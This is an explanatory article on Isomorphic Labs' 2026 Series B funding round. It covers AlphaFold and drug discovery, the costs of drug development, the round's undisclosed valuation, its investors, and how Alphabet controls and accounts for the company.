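# Isomorphic Labs' $2.1 billion Series B for AI drug design

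## Isomorphic Labs and how a drug is discovered

On 12 May 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a London-based Alphabet company that uses artificial intelligence to design drugs, announced that it had raised $2.1 billion in a Series B round led by the American venture capital firm Thrive Capital. This was the second of three rounds in which it has sold new shares to investors. It raised $600 million in the first round in March 2025 and $5 billion in the third in November 2026.

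In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) said the money would pay for further work on its private set of AI models, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), and would move its drug projects "towards the clinic", meaning towards tests in people. R&D World reported at the time that no one had yet taken a drug the company had designed.

### The company and its leaders

Isomorphic began as an idea inside DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind had built AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and was looking for industries in which to use it. Colin Murdoch, who became Isomorphic's first president, recalled in an interview with Isomorphic Labs (2024) that biotechnology and pharmaceuticals looked the most promising and that Alphabet's leaders agreed. *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn* (Pratty, 2026) reports that one of his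 reasons for setting up a separate company was that DeepMind, a laboratory of machine learning researchers and engineers, had no career ladder for the chemists, pharmacologists and biologists needed to design drugs.

Isomorphic Labs was incorporated on 24 February 2021, according to the officers listing in *ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED*, its entry in the UK's official register, Companies House. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, announced the company publicly that November. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*, reported that Hassabis would lead it "in its initial phase" while keeping his job at DeepMind.

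The name comes from mathematics, where an isomorphism is a mapping between two structures that preserves their form. In the founding announcement from Isomorphic Labs (2021), Hassabis suggested that biology and information science might share an underlying structure. He thought biology was probably too messy to describe with a neat set of equations, and therefore well suited to AI, which can find patterns that nobody has written down as laws. The company's whole approach depends on this conjecture.

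Isomorphic announced a second office, in Lausanne, Switzerland, in December 2022 and opened a third, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 2025. Murdoch became president in March 2024 and ran the business day to day, though he too kept a post at Google DeepMind, as chief business officer. In November 2025 the company said it had more than 300 employees and announced that Max Jaderberg would succeed Murdoch on 1 January 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). Jaderberg, who had previously run a research team at DeepMind, had been at Isomorphic from the start and had led its work on AI models as chief AI officer. Murdoch stayed on as an adviser.

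At the time of the Series B, Jaderberg ran the company from day to day and Hassabis was chief executive of both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind. Hassabis gave up the DeepMind job on 5 August 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he remains chief executive of Isomorphic. It is hard to tell how much more of his time Isomorphic gets from the messages to staff that he and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that he would be "leaning into my role at Isomorphic", whereas Pichai wrote that the change would let Hassabis put his full attention on the future of artificial general intelligence.

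### What AlphaFold predicted

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small units that fold up together into a shape. That shape largely determines which other molecules the protein can hold, and so what it does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape of a single protein by experiment takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that biologists had worked out the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

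AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues described, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The program first lines up the sequence with those of related proteins from other organisms. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably sit close together in the folded protein. A neural network uses such clues to build a table of how every amino acid relates to every other, then places them all in space. The program feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

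DeepMind entered the program in CASP14, a 2020 contest in which entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

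AlphaFold 2 had an obvious gap for drug design, because it predicts the protein by itself. In one example from Jumper and colleagues, the protein holds a zinc ion. The program arranged the surrounding atoms correctly but left an empty space where the zinc should be. A drug designer needs to know what goes in that space. The molecule in the body on which a drug acts, usually a protein, is called the *target*, and a molecule that binds to a protein, as most drugs do, is called a *ligand*.

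AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic released together in May 2024, predicts the structure of a protein and its ligand together, a task known as co-folding. It also handles DNA, RNA and antibodies. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe replacing the last part of AlphaFold 2's network with a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. The diffusion model starts with the atoms in random positions and adjusts them step by step until they form a structure.

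The team tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 protein–ligand pairs and counted a prediction as correct if the ligand lay within 2 ångströms of its measured position. It did much better than Vina, a standard program for fitting ligands into proteins, even though Vina had the advantage of starting from the protein's experimentally solved structure. But AlphaFold 3 could also predict plausible but false structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, a new fault that the team had to curb by adding training examples.

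Even with a correct joint structure, much of the work of finding a drug remains. Abramson and colleagues used the molecule LGK974 as one of their illustrations. AlphaFold 3 placed it in its target, a protein called PORCN, with an error of 1 ångström. But somebody else had found LGK974, and it was already in clinical trials. AlphaFold 3 can place a ligand only after the user enters its chemical formula.

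The predicted position also doesn't show how tightly the molecule binds (its *binding affinity*), whether it also binds to other proteins and causes side effects, or whether it would survive the gut and liver long enough to reach the diseased tissue. Isomorphic built IsoDDE to fill some of these gaps. For example, its models estimate binding affinity, which helps chemists decide which molecules are worth making, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains.

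### From target to approved drug

Drug discovery begins with the choice of a target, and the best evidence for one often comes from human genetics. People who inherit a defective gene for PCSK9, a protein that keeps cholesterol in the blood, have low cholesterol and unusually little heart disease. Drug companies inferred that blocking PCSK9 would protect other people too, and the first drugs to block it reached the market in 2015. The evidence for most targets is weaker. If the target is wrong, even a perfectly designed molecule will fail, and the company may not find out until it has tested the drug in hundreds of patients.

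The developer also decides what kind of drug to make. A *small molecule*, such as aspirin, is a compound, usually of a few dozen atoms, that chemists synthesise. Small molecules can often get inside cells, and patients can usually take them as pills. A *biologic* is a much larger molecule, such as an antibody, that living cells produce. Biologics can bind very selectively, but most cannot enter cells, and patients generally need an injection because digestion would destroy the drug. The first PCSK9 drugs were antibodies. Isomorphic works on both small molecules and biologics.

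Chemists next search for a hit, a first molecule that binds to the target. Traditionally, robots test hundreds of thousands of compounds against the protein, one by one. Computer programs can narrow the search by predicting which compounds will fit. For antibodies, researchers may immunise an animal and collect the antibodies it produces, or screen huge collections of antibody fragments in the laboratory.

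A hit is usually a poor drug. It binds its target weakly, binds too many other things, or breaks down in the body within minutes. Chemists therefore make variants, test them, and use the results to decide which to make next, often for years and through hundreds or thousands of compounds. This is difficult because improving one property can worsen another. Adding a greasy group of atoms, for example, may make the molecule bind the target more tightly but also make it harder to dissolve or more toxic. Models that predict several of these properties before anyone makes the compound could save many rounds of this work.

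When one molecule looks good enough on all counts, the company nominates it as its candidate. The molecule does not change after that, and the company spends the remaining years finding out whether it chose the right one.

*Preclinical* tests come first. The developer gives the candidate to animals, usually one rodent species and one other, to look for toxic effects and work out a safe starting dose. It also learns to manufacture the drug consistently. (Companies also use "preclinical" more loosely, for any project that has not yet been tested in people.) If a regulator then gives permission, human trials begin. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers but patients for cancer drugs. Phase 2 looks for early signs that the drug works in perhaps a few hundred people with the disease. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in groups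 that can run to thousands. The developer submits all the results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, which decides whether the developer may sell the drug.

### Time, cost and the part AI can change

The consultancy Deloitte's 2025 report *Be brave, be bold* put the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch at $2.23 billion in 2024 for the twenty companies with the largest research budgets. Such figures include the money lost on drugs that fail, and they depend heavily on whose drugs the researchers count. In a 2020 *JAMA* paper, Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten used public accounts for 63 drugs that American regulators had approved between 2009 and 2018, many of them from smaller firms, and found a median cost of $985 million. Developing a drug costs roughly one to two billion dollars, or somewhat more, and takes ten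 to fifteen years.

*How to improve R&D productivity*, published in 2010 by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives a still useful estimate of how costs split between stages. The costs include failures and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. That forgone return accounts for about half the total. The last column shows where Isomorphic's models apply.

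| Stage | Years | Cost per approved drug ($ million) | Do Isomorphic's models address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a first binding molecule | 1 | 94 | Yes |
| Improving it, up to nomination of a candidate | 3.5 | 580 | Yes |
| Preclinical tests | 1 | 150 | Only by supplying a better candidate |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 273 | As above |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 319 | As above |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 314 | As above |
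| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 48 | No |
| Total | 13.5 | 1,778 | |

On these numbers, the design stages take a third of the time and 38% of the cost. If AI halved the time they take, a drug would still need more than eleven years. Faster laboratory work is valuable, particularly since early spending ties up investors' money for longest, but it cannot transform the industry's economics by itself. A lower failure rate could, since Paul and colleagues found that failures in Phases 2 and 3 raise the cost of each success more than anything else. By then the developer has already paid for nearly everything. The strongest case for a company like Isomorphic is therefore that its drug candidates will be better, which only trials in patients can test.

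The table starts after a target has been chosen, and the models have so far been less useful for choosing one. They can help judge whether a protein has a place where a drug could bind, but whether acting on that protein would help a patient depends on the disease, and the protein's structure does not show this. Isomorphic has since said it wants to work on this problem too. When it announced the later $5 billion round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) listed models of biology and a better understanding of disease among the uses of the money, along with the staff and systems it needs to run clinical trials.

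## What the Series B was and what stayed undisclosed

Bloomberg reported the round on 8 May, four days before the company announced it. *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) cited people familiar with the plan, who said Isomorphic was in advanced discussions to raise more than $2 billion, with Thrive Capital set to lead. One of them said Alphabet was also taking part.

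The announcement of 12 May matched this account. Isomorphic Labs gave the amount as $2.1 billion and named seven investors, with Thrive leading the round. Alphabet and its venture capital arm GV, both existing investors, put in more money. The four new investors were MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company; Temasek, Singapore's state investment company; CapitalG, another Alphabet fund; and the UK government's Sovereign AI Fund. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) described this as the company's second round of outside capital, although three of the seven named investors are Alphabet or part of it.

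Isomorphic said the money would support its "existing hiring targets" as well as the work on IsoDDE and the drug projects. It was looking for clinical staff in addition to AI researchers, engineers and drug designers, which suggests that it was preparing to run its own trials.

Hassabis said Isomorphic had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound" and would now scale up the technology. Jaderberg said the engine had helped the company's own projects reach "key milestones" and had identified viable drug candidates with "unprecedented speed". He didn't say what the milestones were, how many candidates there were or how long they had taken to find, so outsiders cannot check his claims.

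### What Isomorphic left out

In its May announcement, the company gave no date for a first human trial, although Hassabis had said in January that he expected trials to start by the end of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*).

Isomorphic did not disclose its valuation in the round, how much each investor paid, or how it would divide the money between its uses. Reuters reported that the company had completed the round "at an undisclosed valuation". Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Isomorphic on the deal, published a notice in June that disclosed no further terms.

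Dong Jing (董静) wrote in *估值至少达400亿美元*, an October article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Hassabis declined to give the valuation or the size of Alphabet's stake. Dong also wrote that Alphabet had reportedly supplied "a large part" of the $2.1 billion, which could mean a third of it or nearly all of it. In the announcement, Hassabis called the round "a massive vote of confidence" from a diverse group of international investors. But Alphabet already controlled the company, so the more of the money it supplied, the weaker the round is as evidence that outsiders think highly of the company.

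Without a breakdown of the uses, outsiders cannot tell whether the investors were paying mostly for better models or for a first set of trials, or how far Isomorphic had moved from building software to testing drugs. Computers and machine learning researchers can serve every project at once, whereas animal studies and human trials must be funded separately for each drug. The company can also change its stated plans if a project fails or a model works better than expected.

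Isomorphic said least about its drugs, naming no molecule, target or disease. In MedCity News' *This TechBio Startup Just Raised $2B Without Disclosing a Single Detail* (2026), Ben Zercher, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, compared Isomorphic with Altos Labs, a cell-rejuvenation company that launched with $3 billion in 2022. He said both had been far less open than biotech companies usually are when they raise large sums. But he said Altos had at least cited scientific publications to support its idea, which gave a better sense of its preclinical direction than Isomorphic had offered.

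Isomorphic did say on its website that its own projects were mainly in cancer and immunology, as BioSpace noted, and it had recently published test results for IsoDDE. But those two fields include hundreds of possible targets, and good software test results don't show whether any particular molecule will make a good drug.

The secrecy was also unusual for the time. Zercher told BioSpace that over the previous two years AI drug companies had come under pressure to stop making promises about their technology and talk about specific drugs. He thought Isomorphic had escaped that pressure because of its backing from Alphabet and its "DeepMind halo".

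### How a priced round works

A private company can raise money by selling new shares in itself. It usually does so in a series of rounds, which investors label by letter: Series A, Series B and so on. In each one the company agrees a price per share with a lead investor, which also negotiates the other terms, such as who gets a seat on the board. The other investors then usually accept the same price and terms. When the deal closes, the company issues the new shares and receives the money. (If an existing shareholder sold old shares instead, that shareholder would keep the proceeds and the company would get nothing.)

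The price of one share implies a value for the whole company. Multiplying it by the number of shares that exist after the round gives the *post-money valuation*. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation, the value that the investors and the company agreed on for the business as it stood before the deal. The stake that the new shares represent follows directly:

stake sold = amount raised ÷ post-money valuation

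Suppose Isomorphic had 86 million shares before the Series B and sold 14 million new ones at $150 each. These share counts are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The company would raise $2.1 billion, and all 100 million shares would be worth $15 billion at that price. The buyers would own 14% of the company, and the earlier shareholders' stake would fall from 100% to 86%.

Investors call this reduction *dilution*. If the price was fair, it doesn't make the earlier shareholders poorer, because they now own a smaller part of a company with an extra $2.1 billion in cash.

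Existing shareholders can limit their dilution by buying some of the new shares. In the same example, an owner with 80% of the company before the round would fall to 68.8% if it bought none of the new shares, but only to 75.8% if it bought half of them. Calculating how much Alphabet's stake in Isomorphic fell in May would therefore require knowing its stake before the round, its share of the $2.1 billion and the valuation, none of which is public.

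At a post-money valuation of $20 billion, $2.1 billion would buy 10.5% of the company. The $15 billion and $20 billion figures are outside estimates that neither Isomorphic nor its investors have confirmed.

Even when confirmed, a post-money valuation tends to overstate what the whole company would sell for, because it counts every share at the price of the newest and best protected ones. Investors in such rounds usually receive preferred shares, so if the company is later sold cheaply, they get their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. Isomorphic has not said what kind of shares it sold.

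### Looking for the valuation

UK companies must report new shares to Companies House, the official register, within a month of issuing them, and these filings can include the share price. In mid-May 2026, the most recent share issue listed for Isomorphic Labs Limited (company number 13223825) dated from 31 August 2025, so the filings did not show a Series B share price when the round was announced.

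The Series B shares may be in a parent company rather than in that company, as is sometimes the case with such investments. At the end of 2025, the Companies House record still showed a single shareholder, which would fit that arrangement. But the company had filed its latest annual confirmation statement in February 2025, before any outsider had invested, so the record may have been out of date.

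Reports of a later round offer some indirect evidence of the Series B valuation. On 8 October 2026, five months after the Series B, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation* that Isomorphic was negotiating another round. Dong described the valuation under discussion as a big increase on the previous round but gave no figure for that round. By early November, Dina, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that the company was seeking about $5 billion at a higher valuation of about $50 billion.

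Isomorphic raised the $5 billion but declined to disclose the valuation, as MoveTheNeedle.news noted. The $50 billion figure therefore comes from reports about the talks, and the final valuation may have differed. If $50 billion was the post-money valuation, the new investors bought 10% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $45 billion. The table shows what this would mean for the May investors, assuming they bought no more shares in November.

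| | If the Series B valued Isomorphic at $15 billion | If it valued Isomorphic at $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation in May | $12.9 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Stake sold for $2.1 billion | 14% | 10.5% |
| The same stake after the Series C | 12.6% | 9.45% |
| Value of that stake at $50 billion | $6.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Rise in the share price since May | 3 times | 2.25 times |

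Either rise would be very steep for six months in which none of the company's drugs had entered human trials. On 2 November, according to Dina, Jaderberg told a conference that the work was still preclinical and that the company was in its "first innings". The table cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth, or whether both are wrong. A Series B valuation of $30 billion would also be consistent with a large increase by November.

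### The three rounds compared

The Series B was three and a half times the size of the Series A, and the Series C was nearly twice the size of the first two combined. The three rounds total $7.7 billion.

| | Series A | Series B | Series C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 31 March 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
| Amount | $600 million | $2.1 billion | $5 billion |
| Lead | Thrive Capital | Thrive Capital | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital |
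| Other named investors | Alphabet, GV | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund | Andreessen Horowitz and all the earlier investors |
| Main stated uses | Develop the engine; take drug projects into trials | Develop and apply the engine; move drug projects towards trials; hire | Improve the engine; model more of biology; build up the means to run trials |
| Wording on drug projects | "into the clinic" | "towards the clinic" | "setting the stage for clinical entry" |
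| Valuation | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; about $50 billion reported during talks |

Some reports put the first round in the wrong month. Pratty dated it to May 2025, and UKTN's *Isomorphic Labs raises £1.6bn to scale AI drug design engine* (2026) dated it to April. Isomorphic Labs (2025) dated its announcement 31 March. Pratty also said GV co-led the round, but Isomorphic listed it only as a participant.

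The change of leader in November affects how far to trust the prices. Thrive negotiated the Series B as an existing shareholder, and Isomorphic did not seek a rival offer. "We didn't want to spend months road-showing," Hassabis told Bloomberg, as Quartz (2026) reported. Skipping a roadshow, a tour of meetings at which a company pitches to possible investors, saved time and kept the company's plans private, but it also meant that fewer investors could bid. MGX, Temasek and the UK fund found the terms acceptable enough to join, but they might not have set the same price themselves.

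Greenoaks and Sequoia, by contrast, were both new to the company when they led the Series C. Isomorphic Labs called that round "oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more money than it took. A price that new investors negotiate while others are waiting to invest is better evidence of what the market thinks a company is worth. But it still only reflects what investors expect, and these investors also bought before any trial had begun.

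For all three rounds, Isomorphic said it would use the money to improve its engine and bring its drug projects closer to patients. In the Series C announcement, it gave more space to clinical trials and the biology of disease, and said it was bringing in partners to help with the biology. It also planned what it called global infrastructure for "AI-led bioengineering", but didn't explain what that would include.

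In March 2025, Isomorphic Labs said that $600 million would help advance its projects *into* the clinic. Fourteen months later, with no trial under way, it said $2.1 billion would move them *towards* the clinic. The change in preposition may not mean much, but the later wording promised no more than the earlier one, despite the larger sum.

The November announcement added a claim that Isomorphic was getting "positive preclinical results", both in its own cancer and immunology projects and in work with its partners. In May the company had spoken only of milestones and viable candidates. Preclinical results could mean anything from a molecule working on cells in a dish to a full set of animal safety studies, and Isomorphic published no data with the announcement. It again gave no date for a trial.

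### How large the round was

In May, analysts told BioSpace that the Series B was "the second largest biotech round of all time", which was correct for about six months. The ranking was PitchBook's, and the only larger round on it was the $3 billion Altos launched with in 2022.

Isomorphic's own Series C then became the largest round on record, at $2 billion more than Altos had raised, which moved Altos to second and the Series B to third. Jensen (2026) reported in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that Isomorphic's two rounds were the largest in biotech in 2026, so no other company's round that year surpassed the Series B. The three largest rounds on record therefore went to two companies, neither of which had a drug in human trials when it raised the money.

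The Series B also distorted the UK's biotech funding statistics. European Biotechnology's *Isomorphic megadeal lifts UK biotech funding to five-year high* reported figures from the BioIndustry Association, the UK life science trade body, showing that venture capital investment in UK biotech reached £2.05 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The total for the first half of the year, £2.6 billion, was already higher than for any full year from 2022 to 2025. Isomorphic's $2.1 billion, worth about £1.6 billion, made up roughly three quarters of the second-quarter investment. Without it, UK biotech companies would have raised about £1 billion in the half-year.

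## The investors and Alphabet's place among them

Isomorphic named seven investors in the Series B. Three are Alphabet and two funds it finances, GV and CapitalG. The other four are Thrive Capital, MGX, Temasek and the UK government's fund. Based on Alphabet's accounts, these four appear to have supplied at most about a quarter of the $2.1 billion, although that estimate depends on when they paid.

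### Thrive Capital

Thrive is a New York venture capital firm run by its founder, Joshua Kushner. It invests money from university endowments and other institutions and keeps part of the profit. It became known for investing in technology companies such as Instagram and Stripe. The Daily Upside's *AI Drug Designer Isomorphic Details Lofty Plans for $2.1B in New Funding* describes it as a major investor in OpenAI, Google's rival in AI. Thrive also backed the first funding round of Chai Discovery, an American company whose protein models compete directly with Isomorphic's.

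Kushner said Thrive invested again because its "conviction in the team has only deepened" in the year since the Series A. He cited progress on the drug design engine and didn't mention any drug. As a shareholder, Thrive had probably seen more of the company's work than the public had.

Besides a financial return, Thrive gets a stake in several of the companies that might come to dominate AI drug design. OpenAI released a model for life science research in 2026, as Dong noted, so two of Thrive's largest AI investments may compete for the same customers. This could make Isomorphic wary of what it tells its lead investor.

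The OpenAI stake is also a reason to take Thrive's judgement seriously, since a firm with so much money in Google's rival has no obvious motive to do Alphabet a favour. But Thrive had its own interest in the price because it already owned Isomorphic shares. A high price raised the value of those shares on paper, while a low price would have given Thrive more shares for its new money. Which effect was larger depends on how much it had invested before and how much it added in May.

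### Alphabet, GV and CapitalG

Alphabet, Isomorphic's parent company, invested directly and through its two funds. GV, formerly Google Ventures, mostly backs young companies, and CapitalG, formerly Google Capital, backs more mature ones. Alphabet supplies all the money for both funds, but each has its own staff to choose investments, so Isomorphic counted CapitalG as a new investor in May.

Of the private investors, GV has the most experience in medicine. It was an early backer of Foundation Medicine, which analyses the genetics of tumours, and of Verve Therapeutics, a gene-editing company that Eli Lilly bought in 2025. Krishna Yeshwant, a physician and managing partner at GV, praised Isomorphic's team and said its approach could create medicines that "will be better understood earlier in the process". That would be valuable because the most expensive failures in drug development come late.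 In the announcement, CapitalG, whose investments include the data and AI company Databricks, gave no reason for investing.

Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said Isomorphic had made "extraordinary progress" and that the money would help bring treatments to market faster. Alphabet also gains another use for AI research it already pays for. In remarks published by Alphabet, its finance chief has described this research as a foundation for the whole company, including "Waymo or Isomorphic" (Waymo is its driverless taxi company). A successful drug would show that the research can earn money outside search and advertising.

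### MGX and Temasek

MGX is a state-backed company that invests in AI. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, set it up in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture.

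Temasek belongs to Singapore's finance ministry and invests in most industries. It bought a stake in the German vaccine maker BioNTech in 2020. Temasek and MGX are independent of Alphabet in ownership, but Temasek has invested in Alphabet's subsidiaries before. It put $800 million into Verily, a life sciences company, in 2017 and later joined a funding round at Waymo. Mubadala, one of MGX's founders, has also invested in Waymo.

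Neither investor gave a reason in the announcement. Both governments want their countries to have larger AI and biomedical industries, and a shareholding could help them attract a laboratory, a clinical trial or a research agreement. Abu Dhabi in particular could offer patient data, which Isomorphic will need if it wants to model disease. G42 and Mubadala created M42, a health company that runs hospitals and sequences genomes for the national genome programme. Any such plans are speculation, since the announcement mentioned no arrangement of this kind with either country.

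### How much of the money came from outside

Isomorphic Labs called the round "further validation" of its technology, but Alphabet's investment is weak evidence for that claim, because Alphabet would lose much of what it had already spent if the company ran short of cash.

Isomorphic did not publish the split, but Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US financial regulator for the quarter ending 30 June, allows a rough estimate. When a subsidiary sells shares to outsiders, Alphabet reports the cash as proceeds from the "sale of interest in consolidated entities". Money that Alphabet or its funds put into a subsidiary does not count, because Alphabet accounts for them all as one business and cancels out payments between them.

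In the quarter of the Series B, these proceeds totaled $558 million across all of Alphabet's subsidiaries. If the outside investors had paid in full by 30 June, they supplied at most 27% of the $2.1 billion, and Alphabet and its funds supplied at least $1.5 billion. The same method gives upper limits on the outside investors' share of Isomorphic's Series A and of the $16 billion Waymo raised in February 2026.

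| Round | Amount raised | Outside money received by all Alphabet subsidiaries that quarter | Largest possible outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Series A, March 2025 | $600 million | $400 million | 67% |
| Waymo, February 2026 | $16 billion | $3.2 billion | 20% |
| Isomorphic Series B, May 2026 | $2.1 billion | $558 million | 27% |

The limit for the Series B would be too low if some investors paid after June, or if Alphabet recorded part of their money elsewhere in its accounts. It would be too high if another subsidiary also sold shares in that quarter. Still, the estimate fits the report Dong relayed that Alphabet supplied "a large part" of the round.

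At a valuation of $15 billion to $20 billion, $558 million would buy only 3% to 4% of Isomorphic. Outside investors put in hundreds of millions of dollars, a large bet on a company with no drug in trials. But the round reached $2.1 billion, making it one of the largest in biotech, because Alphabet paid for most of it.

A lead investor negotiates the share price whether it buys a tenth of the new shares or all of them, so even a small outside investment can set a real price. Alphabet had little reason to bargain hard, since an owner that buys the same proportion of the new shares as it already holds of the old ones keeps the same stake at any price. If Alphabet bought close to that proportion, only the outside buyers stood to lose much by overpaying. Thrive, which negotiated for them, had mixed incentives because it was already a shareholder.

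The best answer to these doubts is that all the existing investors, including Thrive, MGX and Temasek, bought shares again in the Series C in November (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). By then they had seen six more months of the company's work.

These repeat purchases are weaker evidence of confidence in the company than those of the round's new lead investors, though. Existing shareholders often join a later round to avoid dilution or because staying out would look like a loss of faith, and even a token purchase counts as taking part. The November round also included what Isomorphic Labs called "continued significant investment from Alphabet", again without a figure.

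### How Alphabet controls and reports on Isomorphic

Alphabet groups its businesses into Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets, which covers everything outside Google. Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, lists Isomorphic and Waymo among the Other Bets. According to the report, the company's structure is meant to help each business prosper through "strong leaders and independence".

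The independence has limits. Alphabet includes a company in its accounts if it holds a majority of the votes, or if it directs the activities that most affect the company's results and has a large enough financial interest in those results. It then reports all of that company's revenue and losses, however much of it outsiders own, and shows the outsiders' part separately as *noncontrolling interests*. Across all Alphabet subsidiaries, these rose from $3.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $7.1 billion in June 2026. These are accounting values, which can be far below what the outsiders' shares would sell for.

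These accounts don't show Isomorphic's results separately. Other Bets had revenue of $793 million in the first half of 2026, mainly from driverless taxis and internet services, and an operating loss of $3.9 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. It lost another $2.05 billion in the third quarter, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Alphabet attributed the larger first-half loss mostly to staff pay and outside services but did not break it down by business, so outsiders can't use these figures to work out what Isomorphic spends.

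The accounting also removes one possible motive for wanting a high valuation. When Alphabet owns part of a company it doesn't control, a rise in the share price can add to its profit. Such gains came to $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from SpaceX and a private company that Alphabet does not name. But when a subsidiary sells shares at a higher price and Alphabet keeps control, the effect goes straight to shareholders' equity on Alphabet's balance sheet. A high price for Isomorphic therefore adds nothing to Alphabet's reported profit for now. It could add a great deal if Alphabet later sold enough shares to lose control, because it would then have to revalue its remaining stake.

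Alphabet is already giving up control of one business in this way. In March 2026 it agreed to put GFiber, its internet provider, into a new company in return for $1.5 billion in cash, a $2 billion loan note and 49.99% of the shares. Once the deal closes, Alphabet will stop including GFiber's revenue and losses in its own results. Hassabis told Bloomberg that a complete separation of Isomorphic from Alphabet was "definitely" possible, The Daily Upside reported.

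### Why sell part of a subsidiary

Alphabet could easily have paid for the whole Series B. It held $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, and it spent $2.1 billion about every four days on data centres, equipment and other capital projects. It must have wanted something from outside investors besides their money, at least in May.

Companies usually sell part of a subsidiary to share its costs. Outside money reduces the cash Alphabet must provide, but it hardly changes the results its shareholders see. Other Bets still includes the full operating loss, and Alphabet described outsiders' share of its subsidiaries' losses as "not material". Sharing costs may matter more later, because running several large clinical trials at once could cost far more than designing the drugs did. By then, Isomorphic would already have outside investors it could ask for more money.

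Waymo has gone further in raising outside money. Its February round valued it at $126 billion, and in October it borrowed $5 billion from lenders including PIMCO and Blackstone, its first debt financing. Hong wrote that Waymo was relying more on outside investors and lenders to fund its growth. But Waymo was already giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week at the time of the February round, so its lenders could assess an operating business. Isomorphic has no drug to sell and would find it much harder to borrow on that scale.

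Selling shares to outsiders also produces a market price. Without one, Alphabet would have to estimate what Isomorphic was worth, and the next investor would have little reason to trust that estimate. Unlike Waymo, Isomorphic didn't publish its valuation, so only the company, its investors and perhaps its staff know the price.

A subsidiary such as Isomorphic can pay staff partly in its own shares, which helps it compete for machine learning researchers who would give up the chance of large share awards at an AI laboratory. Alphabet's stock would barely move if Isomorphic found a successful drug, but Isomorphic's own shares could multiply in value. The price in a funding round helps employees judge what an offer of shares is worth, although they usually hold ordinary shares, which are worth less than preferred ones.

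This kind of pay can be expensive for the parent. Alphabet recorded a $2.1 billion charge for employee compensation at Waymo in the last quarter of 2025, shortly before Waymo announced its new valuation. In the first half of 2026, about $1.1 billion of Alphabet's $15.2 billion in share-based pay was in awards it did not expect to settle in its own stock. Some of that was presumably in shares of its subsidiaries. Isomorphic has not described its pay in detail.

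Outside investment also makes Isomorphic less dependent on Alphabet. Once it has the $2.1 billion, it does not have to compete with data centres for Alphabet's funds each year, and Alphabet has to consider the other shareholders before redirecting the company to suit Google.

DeepMind, which Hassabis co-founded, lacked that protection. After Google bought it, he and his co-founders spent several years trying to separate it or secure its independence, ten people told Reuters (2025). They did not succeed. Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we’re at the foothills of the singularity* describes how competition in AI later made DeepMind central to Google's product work. Unlike DeepMind under Google, Isomorphic has its own shareholders.

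Isomorphic is still close to Alphabet, however. Alphabet supplied much of the money, and Hassabis is now also Alphabet's chief scientist. Dong argued that the two posts make him a link between Alphabet's AI strategy and Isomorphic's business. That should give Isomorphic good access to research and computing, but the person best placed to defend its independence also works for Alphabet.

### The missing biotech investors

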